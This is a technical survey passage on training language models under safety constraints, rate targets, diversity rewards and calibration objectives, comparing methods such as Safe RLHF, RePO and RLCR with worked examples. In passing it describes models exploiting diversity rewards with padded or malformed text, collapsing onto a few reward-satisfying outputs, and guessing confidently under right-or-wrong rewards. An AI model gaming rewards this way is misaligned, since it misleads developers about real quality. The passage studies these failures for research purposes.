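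RePO uses cost to split each batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses contribute only their helpfulness to the update. For unsafe responses, the update weights helpfulness by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harm by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so at $\lambda=15$ harm gets about 94% of the weight. Since the measured violation is never negative, $\lambda$ can rise but not fall. A language model gives every possible string some probability, including harmful ones, so it cannot satisfy a strict limit on all responses, and $\lambda$ would grow indefinitely. Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for one model and 80 for another.

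They compared the two methods on two small open models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The cost model rated responses to held-out prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the safety of responses to a largely different set of prompts.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
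| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF clearly shows compensation. Its average cost is far below the limit, yet the cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe. Peng and colleagues also tracked Alpaca-7B's training over five random seeds, in batches of 128 responses. In the last steps, about a third of each batch was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few responses under RePO.

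Peng and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the positive part alone, but the models also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B in the table, they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released instead of training a matched one. For Llama, they trained with both methods but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. The cost model that graded the responses had also guided the training. GPT-4o ranked the methods the same way, so RePO probably did not just exploit quirks of the cost model. But GPT-4o's percentages were much lower, which suggests that neither method made the models as safe as the cost model implied.

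### One multiplier for every example

RePO still gives every violation the same weight, however easy it is to fix. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier. The method is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so it uses fixed responses instead of sampling new ones. It aims to minimise an average loss $\ell_0$ while keeping a second loss $\ell$ at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$ on every example.

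Write $v_i=\ell_i-\varepsilon$ for the violation on example $i$, which is negative when the example meets the limit with room to spare. An ordinary Lagrangian would add $\lambda_i v_i$ for each example. With neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the best multipliers for that sum need not lead to a solution of the original problem. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term:

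$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\ell_{0,i}+\alpha\left(v_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\right)_+^2-\frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}\right]$$

The subscript + sets negative values to zero. When the bracket is positive, the penalty works out as $\lambda_i v_i+\alpha v_i^2$. The pressure on an example's constraint is the derivative of the penalty with respect to $v_i$:

$$w_i=\max(0,\;\lambda_i+2\alpha v_i)$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda_i=3$, an example that violates the limit by 2 has weight 7. One that meets the limit with 1 to spare has weight 1, and one with 2 to spare has weight 0. Examples well within the limit therefore get zero weight, whereas an average constraint gives them the same weight as the rest. Each time an example appears in a batch, its multiplier rises in proportion to its violation, or falls if it meets the limit. These updates require storing one number per example but no extra pass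 through the model. In one task, an epoch took 910 seconds, compared with 939 with an average constraint.

Every quantity in the sum, including $\lambda_i$, depends on the model's behaviour on one example. By the separability test, this is therefore a per-example objective whose weights adapt during training. It scores each example more carefully to address failures that an aggregate term can miss.

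Some limits can't be met, for instance because an example is mislabeled, and the multiplier on such an example would keep growing. Hounie and colleagues let training relax the threshold for example $i$ from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+u_i$, with a penalty of $\beta u_i^2$, where $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. At the optimum, the derivative of this penalty equals the multiplier, so $u_i=\lambda_i/(2\beta)$. An example with a multiplier of 20 gets a relaxation of 1 when $\beta=10$. Training doesn't require computing $u_i$, because the relaxation amounts to shrinking the multipliers. A simpler rule, such as requiring 99% of examples to meet the limit, would allow violations of any size on the remaining 1%.

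### What the per-example limits achieved

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with small models:

- **Safety.** A 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to stay close to a helpful reference model on ordinary prompts. The probability of a standard refusal had to be high on every harmful prompt and low on every harmless one.
- **Function calling.** Models with about a billion parameters chose whether to call an external tool, ask a follow-up question, answer directly or report that no suitable tool existed. The correct choice had to reach a minimum log-probability on every query, and the wrong ones had to stay below a maximum.
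- **Re-ranking.** A model ordered ten passages by relevance to a query and favoured short ones. The correct passage had to outscore each of the other nine by a set margin.

For each task, they measured the mean of the main objective and the average violation on the worst 5% of test examples. Lower values are better for both.

| Task | Worst 5%, average limit | Worst 5%, pointwise limit | Objective, average limit | Objective, pointwise limit |
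|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Function calling | 18 | 9.4 | 7 ± 1 | 7.5 ± 0.5 |
| Re-ranking | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |

The tail shrank in all three tasks. The mean objective was slightly worse in function calling, by less than the variation between runs, although Hounie and colleagues write that it improved in all three.

A model that meets a threshold on every example also meets it on average, so at the same threshold the best model under the pointwise limit cannot do better on the objective than the best one under the average limit. When a pointwise run does better, either the thresholds differed or training under the average limit ended far from its optimum. The thresholds differed greatly in re-ranking, where the average runs had to reach a mean margin of 50 to 100 points, while the pointwise runs needed a margin of only 1 or 3 on each query. The scores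 were therefore on different scales, and the fiftyfold gap between 120 and 2.4 exaggerates the benefit. Rankings don't depend on the scale, and they also favour the pointwise limit, which put the correct passage in the top three for up to 90% of queries, compared with 81% for the best average run.

In function calling, the pointwise limit mainly made performance more even across categories. The Llama model trained with the average constraint had an F1 score of 87 out of 100 for recognising that no tool was suitable, but only 60 for knowing when to ask a follow-up question. With the pointwise limit, it scored 79 and 77. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. The mean over categories was 78.5 with the pointwise limit and 74.8 with the average constraint, though a standard preference method with a fixed penalty reached 80.1.

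### Why a tighter average left the tail in place

Lowering the limit on the average cost guarantees a small tail only if the costs cluster closely around the average. In the ten-prompt example, suppose a developer lowers the limit from 0 to −0.9. The model can comply by lowering the cost of its nine safe answers from −1 to about −1.56 and leaving the harmful one at +5. Easy examples usually take the least training to improve, and a reduction on an easy example lowers the average as much as an equal reduction on a hard one.

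In Hounie and colleagues' re-ranking experiment, raising the required mean margin from 50 to 100 did not reduce the violation on the worst 5% of queries, which fluctuated between 112 and 145. They say that larger fixed penalties did not reduce it either, but their detailed results contradict this. The largest penalty they tried reduced the violation on those queries from over 200 to 21, although it also removed most of the preference for short passages.

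In the safety task, tightening the average limit did work, raising refusals on held-out harmful prompts from 40% under the loosest limit to 100% under the strictest. This is plausibly because the constraint applies to the log-probability of a refusal, which cannot exceed zero. Easy prompts can therefore offset only limited shortfalls on harder ones, and they can offset less as the limit approaches zero. The margins in re-ranking have no such ceiling.

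On the safety task, the pointwise and average-constrained models both refused essentially all harmful prompts, but the average-constrained model lost more helpfulness. In comparisons with the base model on ordinary instructions, where 50% means parity, the pointwise model won 45.0% and the average-constrained model 41.2%. A separate classifier rated 96.6% and 96.4% of their responses harmless, respectively. Hounie and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness under the average limit to a larger drift from the reference model, but their figures for that drift conflict. One table gives a divergence of 5 for the average run, and another gives 0.17, barely above the 0.15 of the pointwise run. The relaxed version recovered some helpfulness, winning 46.8% of comparisons, but refused only 73% of harmful prompts.

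A limit that holds on every training example may not hold on every prompt a user might send. In early experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, Hounie and colleagues found that pointwise constraints changed the distribution of losses on the training set but barely changed it on the test set. They then built a new training set from a larger collection, keeping only examples that had labels from more than two annotators, all in agreement. The safety results above come from this cleaner data.

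### The case for limiting only the average

Clean labels matter because a strict limit is sensitive to every error in the scores. Suppose a cost model makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 on 10,000 prompts. The errors nearly cancel in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01. But a pointwise limit of zero applies to each prompt separately, so no error can offset another. The cost model will overstate the harm by more than 2 on about 230 prompts, and by nearly 4 on the worst of them. The model being trained has to become overcautious on each of these prompts to bring the measured cost below zero.

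Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reject per-response limits in training because they would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". They do not develop the point, but they give evidence that cost models can be badly wrong. Experts reviewed a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts and confirmed at least 714 as safe, but Safe RLHF's own cost model rated only 94 as safe. The cost model often reacted to words such as "dangerous" in harmless answers. A pointwise limit based on it would penalize more than 600 harmless answers. The test may favor the replacement cost model that Pandit and colleagues propose, since they also built the set of prompts. Peng and colleagues, however, trained RePO against a cost model from the Safe RLHF project without losing helpfulness, at least as measured by their reward model.

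Pandit and colleagues keep the limit $d$ on the average and replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\;0\big)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost of the optimal model within $\epsilon$ of the limit. The formula resembles RePO's, but it averages before taking the positive part. For the ten prompts with a limit of zero, the penalty is $\lambda\max(-0.4,0)=0$, so the harmful answer incurs no penalty.

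In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model beat Safe RLHF with win rates of 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. They changed both the cost model and the objective, so the result doesn't show which change helped. When they choose among several sampled responses at inference time, they apply the positive part to each response separately, which they note is the more conservative penalty.

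A stronger reason to limit the average is that developers can test it statistically. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) hold back some prompts and train the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, in which the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must not exceed the threshold. They then compute an upper confidence bound on the mean cost over the held-back prompts. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. If users' prompts come from the same distribution as the held-back prompts and the sample mean is roughly normal, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

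In 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and $\delta=0.1$, the method never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. In a single comparison across five thresholds, Chittepu and colleagues found that their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

"Unsafe" here refers to the average under the learned cost model, so compensation can still occur. Take 4,000 held-back prompts with the costs of the ten-prompt example, nine at −1 for every one at +5. Their standard deviation is 1.8, and the 90% upper bound on the mean is

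$$-0.4+1.28\times\frac{1.8}{\sqrt{4000}}\approx-0.36$$

The model passes a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. The pessimistic limit used in training gives some protection, because it penalises spread by adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to the left-hand side of the constraint. With Chittepu and colleagues' settings and batches of 64, the left-hand side would be about 0.84, which exceeds the limit of zero. The multiple shrinks as batches grow, however, and with batches of 4,096 the same costs would satisfy the training limit too.

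Testing a model on randomly chosen prompts cannot certify that a limit holds on every prompt. If the model gives no harmful answer to 4,000 such prompts, the 90% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is still about 580 in a million.

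## Setting how often a kind of output appears

Developers want harmful answers to be as rare as possible, but they want some other kinds of output to appear at an intermediate rate. For example, a developer might want half of a model's invented biographies to be about women, or a request for a coin flip to produce heads half the time. A score for a single output can't express such a goal, because a biography of a woman is no better or worse than one of a man.

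Let $m$ be the share of outputs that have some feature. If each output with the feature receives a reward of $c$ and every other output receives 0, the average reward is $cm$. This is linear in $m$, so it is highest at 100% when $c$ is positive and at 0% when $c$ is negative. When $c$ is zero, every rate gives the same average reward. No value of $c$ therefore makes 50% the single best rate. A squared penalty on the distance between $m$ and 50% would make it the best rate, and a reward combined with a KL penalty can do so too.

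### The nearest distribution with the right rate

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the distribution $p$ that has the target rate and the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces the feature at rate $A$ and the target is $m$. Part of the divergence depends only on these two rates:

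$$m\ln\frac{m}{A}+(1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-A}$$

The rest measures how much $p$ reshuffles the outputs that have the feature among themselves, and likewise the outputs that lack it. Reshuffling does nothing for the rate, so the nearest distribution avoids it. It multiplies the probability of every output with the feature by $m/A$ and that of every other output by $(1-m)/(1-A)$. Equivalently,

$$p(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(y)},\qquad \lambda=\ln\frac{m}{1-m}+\ln\frac{1-A}{A}$$

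Raising a feature's frequency from 10% to 50% of outputs makes outputs with the feature 5 times as likely and the others 5/9 times as likely. The ratio between the two factors is 9, so $\lambda=\ln 9\approx 2.2$. If one biography of a woman was twice as likely as another before the change, it still is afterward. With several features, each has its own $\lambda$. Khalifa and colleagues find the $\lambda$s numerically. They sample texts from the reference model, weight each by the exponential factor, and adjust the $\lambda$s until the weighted rates match the targets.

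The formula for $p$ is the same as the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. So $p$ is the optimum for a reward of $\varphi$ with KL weight $\beta=1/\lambda$, here about 0.46. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove the general equivalence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They also correctly note that reward maximisation can't define a 50% target, because it scores one sequence at a time. But a developer who knows $\lambda$ can train towards that target using a reward computed on single outputs. The population-level step is finding $\lambda$, which requires the rate $A$.

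*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the closed formula above and suggests estimating $A$ from a batch of the reference model's outputs. The formula also shows that the KL weight alone doesn't determine the final rate, since the same value of $\lambda$ that takes one model from 10% to 50% takes another from 50% to 90%. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) concludes that distribution matching is strictly more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a single rate, the practical difference is that the developer chooses the target and calculates $\lambda$, instead of choosing $\beta$ and accepting the resulting rate. If training doesn't reach the optimum, she can also adjust $\lambda$ during training, as the Lagrangian method does.

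### The rates that early experiments reached

To sample from $p$, Khalifa and colleagues train a model on texts they draw, raising the log-probability of each text with a weight equal to its probability under $p$ divided by its probability under the model that produced it. When the share of biographies about women has to rise from 7.4% to 50%, a biography of a woman initially gets 12.5 times the weight of a biography of a man. They applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia biographies.

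| Run | Feature | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Four rates at once | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |

The two decreases nearly reached their targets, but the increases fell further short, and science, the rarest topic, moved less than half the way to its target. In each of four further runs, the target was for every biography to be about one profession and half to be about women. The share of women reached 28.8% for scientists and 37.7% for business people, and between 75% and 93% of the texts were about the right profession. The formula for $\lambda$ is exact for one feature, so the shortfall presumably arose because the trained model had not reached $p$.

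Korbak and colleagues reduced the noise in the updates by subtracting a baseline. They report progress towards the target on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 50% target for women, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.80 with the original method and 0.81 with the baseline. The divergence from the ideal distribution $p$ was 0.39 before training, 0.74 after the original method and 0.33 with the baseline. The original method therefore moved the rate most of the way to the target but left the model further from $p$ than before training. Korbak and colleagues left ordinary reward methods out of the rate experiments because they considered them unsuited to such targets, so they did not test whether a reward of $\varphi$ with $\beta=1/\lambda$ would have done as well.

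### How reward training loses variety

Khalifa and colleagues compared methods on goals that every text should meet, such as being rated very positive by a classifier. When the model was trained with a reward and a KL penalty, two sentences made up about 80% of 10,000 samples. Both satisfied the classifier, and one was a thank-you to readers for supporting journalism. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no quality metric computed on single outputs can detect such a collapse, because each output scores well on that metric.

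A right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage a model to keep its variety. As Dymetman explains, a model that always writes the same correct proof and one that spreads its answers over a thousand correct proofs both score 1. Between such models, a KL penalty favours the one closer to the reference model's own mix of correct answers. But the penalty has less influence as $\beta$ shrinks, and if a model can't reproduce that mix exactly, training may then remove most of its variety for a small gain in correctness.

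Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Each token the model generates depends only on the one before, so the model can't reproduce the reference model's mix of the nine correct sequences. At $\lambda=2$, close to the value for moving a rate from 10% to 50%, it still spread its output over about 19 of the 27 possible sequences. At $\lambda=5$, three sequences held 97% of the probability, and at $\lambda=10$ a single sequence did. The same kind of model could have come much closer to the ideal mix, at a total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability) of 0.37 instead of 0.67. A model that could represent the mix also collapsed at large $\lambda$ when Dymetman trained it by gradient steps. An example this small can't show how severe the problem is in a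 large model, but it suggests that demanding nearly 100% correctness puts variety at greater risk than moving a rate to a middle value.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the KL penalty preserves diversity, which keeps falling without it, but somewhat lowers training accuracy and can hold back a weak model. Adding a bonus for randomness does not reliably help, since *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such a bonus fails once a model has become confident in a poor solution.

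Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead make the reference model's mix of correct answers the explicit target. They train with a family of divergences whose effect ranges from concentrating the model on a few likely answers to making it cover all of them. On a benchmark of theorem proving in the formal language Lean, their method solved more problems across repeated attempts than any earlier method they compared. They also found a trade-off between this coverage and single-attempt precision.

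### Targets for the answers to one prompt

A developer may want a particular mix of answers to one prompt. This is a per-example objective under the separability test, because an example includes all the model's attempts at its prompt. However, a fixed reward for each attempt isn't enough, because the value of an answer depends on how often the other attempts repeat it.

In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) started from a model that wrote solutions to mathematics problems about equally often in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French. Training that rewarded only correct answers made it concentrate on Chinese with one set of problems and on Spanish with another. In their method, the model answers each prompt several times. The simplest reward for each answer is the target frequency of its language minus that language's observed frequency among those answers. If each language's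 target is 20% and eight of sixteen answers are in English, each English answer gets −0.3, while a lone Hindi answer gets about +0.14.

This steered the frequencies towards the target. For uneven targets, rewards derived from KL and related divergences came closer to the target than the simple difference did. A language that never appears among the samples can't be rewarded, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to use all five. To include correctness, they tried both adding a correctness reward and multiplying by correctness. Adding gives a wrong answer some credit for being in a rare language, whereas multiplying adjusts the reward of correct answers only.

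A seemingly simpler design gives every answer one shared score for how well the group matches the target. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, explain why it fails. Once GRPO has subtracted the group's mean, identical rewards all become zero and the model learns nothing. They compare each answer's target probability $q(x_i)$ with its frequency among the other answers:

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

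If six of eight flips of a fair coin come up heads, each head is compared with the other seven flips, five of which are heads, and gets −0.43. Each tail gets +0.71. Leaving out the answer being scored removes a small bias that would push the model towards fewer distinct answers.

Their tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters show why such training is needed. The model could usually describe a distribution correctly but still failed to sample from it. When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, it assigned heads a probability of 0.678. Training reduced this to 0.041, still about eight times the target. Methods that did not change the model's parameters removed at most 19% of the overall error. Supervised training on the target probabilities could correct the distribution, but in their experiments it damaged the model's general abilities.

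### Rewards for variety and for the best of several answers

Nobody can specify the right frequencies for stories or ideas, so developers reward differences between answers. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies an answer's quality by its average distance from the other answers in the group, measured on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a trained classifier to decide which answers are equivalent, so an answer that differs only in wording earns less. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix of similarities between answers. For two answers with similarity $s$, this is $1-s^2$, which is zero for duplicates and 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9.

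The way a diversity reward is calculated matters. Suppose eight answers consist of two texts, each repeated four times. Every answer is far from four of the other seven, so a reward based on average distance gives it 57% of the possible credit. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the distance to the closest other answer, which would be zero here. Multiplying quality by distance can also favour a worse answer. For example, an answer with quality 0.5 and distance 0.4 scores 0.20, while one with quality 0.9 and distance 0.1 scores 0.09. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that models can exploit diversity rewards with irrelevant, malformed or padded text, so it gives them only to answers above a quality threshold set for each prompt. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also combines its rewards for varied genre, style and tone with a hard quality requirement.

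Training a model to give more varied responses need not lower their quality. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* reports much greater diversity in meaning with no loss of quality on tasks from summarisation to reasoning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that, across five benchmarks, training on both diversity and quality produced better and more novel answers than training on quality alone. In another setting, it reports improvements in both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over several attempts. The paper attributes the gain to exploration, since a model that tries more approaches during training finds better ones.

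Another option is to reward the best of $k$ samples, a score known as pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p_x$ on each independent attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p_x)^k$. Maximising pass@k can lower single-attempt accuracy. Suppose that, in a set of cases the model can't distinguish, answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B 40%. To maximise single-attempt accuracy, the model should always output A, which gives 60% accuracy. To maximise pass@2, it should output A 60% of the time and B the other 40%. At least one of two attempts is then correct in 76% of cases, but a single attempt is correct in only 52%. This is worthwhile if someone can check the candidates, but harmful if the user sees just one.

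In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write $k$ distinct answers in one response and rewarded it for the number that were correct. An ordinary reward can score variety here because the whole set is a single output. When a question has one correct answer, the reward equals pass@k for the set. They compared an 8-billion-parameter model trained to give three answers with a model trained to give one and sampled three times.

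| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | Distinct answers | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | single | 0.62 | 62% | 50% |
| Medical diagnosis | set of three | 0.79 | 100% | 42% |
| Questions with missing facts | single | 0.17 | 59% | 19% |
| Questions with missing facts | set of three | 0.27 | 100% | 19% |
| Programming | single | 0.98 | 70% | 29% |
| Programming | set of three | 1.35 | 99% | 49% |

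In diagnosis, the single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 42% when Puri and colleagues prompted it for three answers without retraining it, and 99% of its answers were distinct. Asking for several answers therefore seems to account for both the variety and the lost accuracy, while multi-answer training accounts for most of the extra correct diagnoses.

The programming gain should be discounted somewhat. The untrained model scored 34% when prompted for three programs, so single-answer training was a weak baseline. Programs also counted as distinct if their syntax differed, even when they used the same method. In an example Puri and colleagues give to illustrate diversity, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths.

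### When the overall rate is right and single prompts are wrong

Khalifa and colleagues' model wrote biographies without a prompt, so there was only one distribution to correct. An assistant has a separate distribution for each prompt, and a target for how often a feature appears across all of them is an aggregate term. The set of distributions that meets this target while staying closest to the originals uses the same $\lambda$ for every prompt. It therefore multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^\lambda$ even where the prompt already determines whether the feature should appear.

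Suppose 40% of requests are for biographies of named men, 20% for named women and 40% for invented people. A truthful model that invents women as often as men would write about women 40% of the time. A developer sets 40% as the target for a model that currently writes about women 24% of the time. Reaching the target requires a factor $e^\lambda$ of about 6.9.

| Request | Written as a woman, before | After | Correct |
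|---|---|---|---|
| Named man | 1% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Named woman | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Invented person | 10% | 43.5% | 50% |
| All requests | 24% | 40% | 40% |

The overall rate is now exactly right, but one in fifteen biographies of named men gives the subject the wrong sex, and invented people are still men more often than women. A target of 50% would give the wrong sex to about 13% of the named men, even though it sounds more neutral. The correct overall rate also depends on the mix of requests, so a target that suits the training prompts may be wrong for users' requests.

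Monitoring the overall rate won't reveal errors that cancel out across occupations. If women make up 90% of generated nurses and 10% of generated engineers, and there are equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50%. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets a target for each occupation and averages the absolute errors. With a target of 50% for both occupations, the average error in this example is 40 percentage points.

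Setting a target for each prompt solves the problem only if the target fits that prompt. If a prompt asks for a biography of a named person, a 50% target for the subject's sex is as wrong as an overall quota. Kulkarni and colleagues' method allows a different target for each prompt, but they used one target for all prompts in each experiment. One target suited every prompt because a solution could be written in any of the five languages. For biographies, someone would have to decide which requests leave the subject's sex open and apply the target only to those.

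Developers can sometimes set a rate through the prompts instead of training it. In *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), the request for a biography states the subject's gender, so whoever writes the prompts can get a 50/50 or 75/25 split by choosing how many to send for each gender. This suits synthetic data, where one party controls every prompt, but not an assistant whose users write their own.

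## Calibration: matching stated confidence to accuracy

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A single answer can't show whether 70% was the right figure, so calibration is a property of a population of answers. Developers can nevertheless train for it with a score computed on one answer at a time.

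### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across confidence bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score is the average of $(q-z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

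$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=p$, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. For an answer that is correct 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 at 0.9 and 0.30 at 1. The absolute gap $|q-z|$ is not a proper scoring rule, because overstating confidence lowers the expected penalty. For the same answer, it falls from 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 to 0.30 at 1.

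The Brier score also measures more than calibration. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers given with confidence $q_k$, $a_k$ their accuracy, and $\bar a$ the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_k w_k(q_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures discrimination, which is large when high-confidence answers are correct much more often than low-confidence ones. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the miscalibration part as an alternative to ECE because it doesn't require an arbitrary number of bins.

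Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. If it assigns each answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. If it instead assigns 1.0 to five answers that are all right, and 0.2 to five of which one is right, its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score falls to 0.08 because discrimination rises from 0 to 0.16. The second model is more useful because a user can tell which answers to check.

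A penalty on ECE alone has a degenerate solution in which the model learns its average accuracy and states it as its confidence for every question. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can reward this kind of collapse. A model that chooses its own answers can do even worse by giving only wrong answers, all with zero confidence, which brings both ECE and the Brier score to zero. A proper scoring rule therefore needs a separate reward for correct answers.

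ECE has other drawbacks as a training target. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that ECE depends on the number and boundaries of the bins. It is also biased on small samples. If a model's stated confidence is 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin of ten answers still averages 0.12. A small change in confidence can also make ECE jump. Suppose a model is always right on half its questions and always wrong on the rest. A stated confidence of 0.5 throughout gives an ECE of zero, but 0.49 on the questions it gets right and 0.51 on the others gives 0.51 if a bin boundary lies between the two values.

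### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages confident guessing

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. Because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, it doesn't train the model to match its confidence to its accuracy.

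*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Under this remedy, a quiz with a stated threshold $t$ gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $4p-3$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.75.

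The right-or-wrong reward also affects the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers. When a model can't tell cases apart, it maximises the reward by always giving the answer that is most often right, so it ends up giving that answer with probability 1 even if it is right only 60% of the time. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of sharpening in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics. Its average confidence, computed from the probabilities of its own tokens, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error in the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

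Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, without a bonus for randomness, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. This claim is too strong, because a mixture of correct responses earns as much reward as a single one.

### Adding a score for confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

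$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. This is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$ and so rises with $p$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, stated with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.09, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets 0.

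RLCR's reward is closely related to the quiz. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the quiz over many thresholds gives a reward under which stating the true probability is optimal. If threshold $t$ has density $2(1-t)$, and a model with confidence $c$ answers whenever $t<c$, its average score for a right answer is

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2$$

Its average score for a wrong answer is $-\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2$. These are exactly RLCR's rewards.

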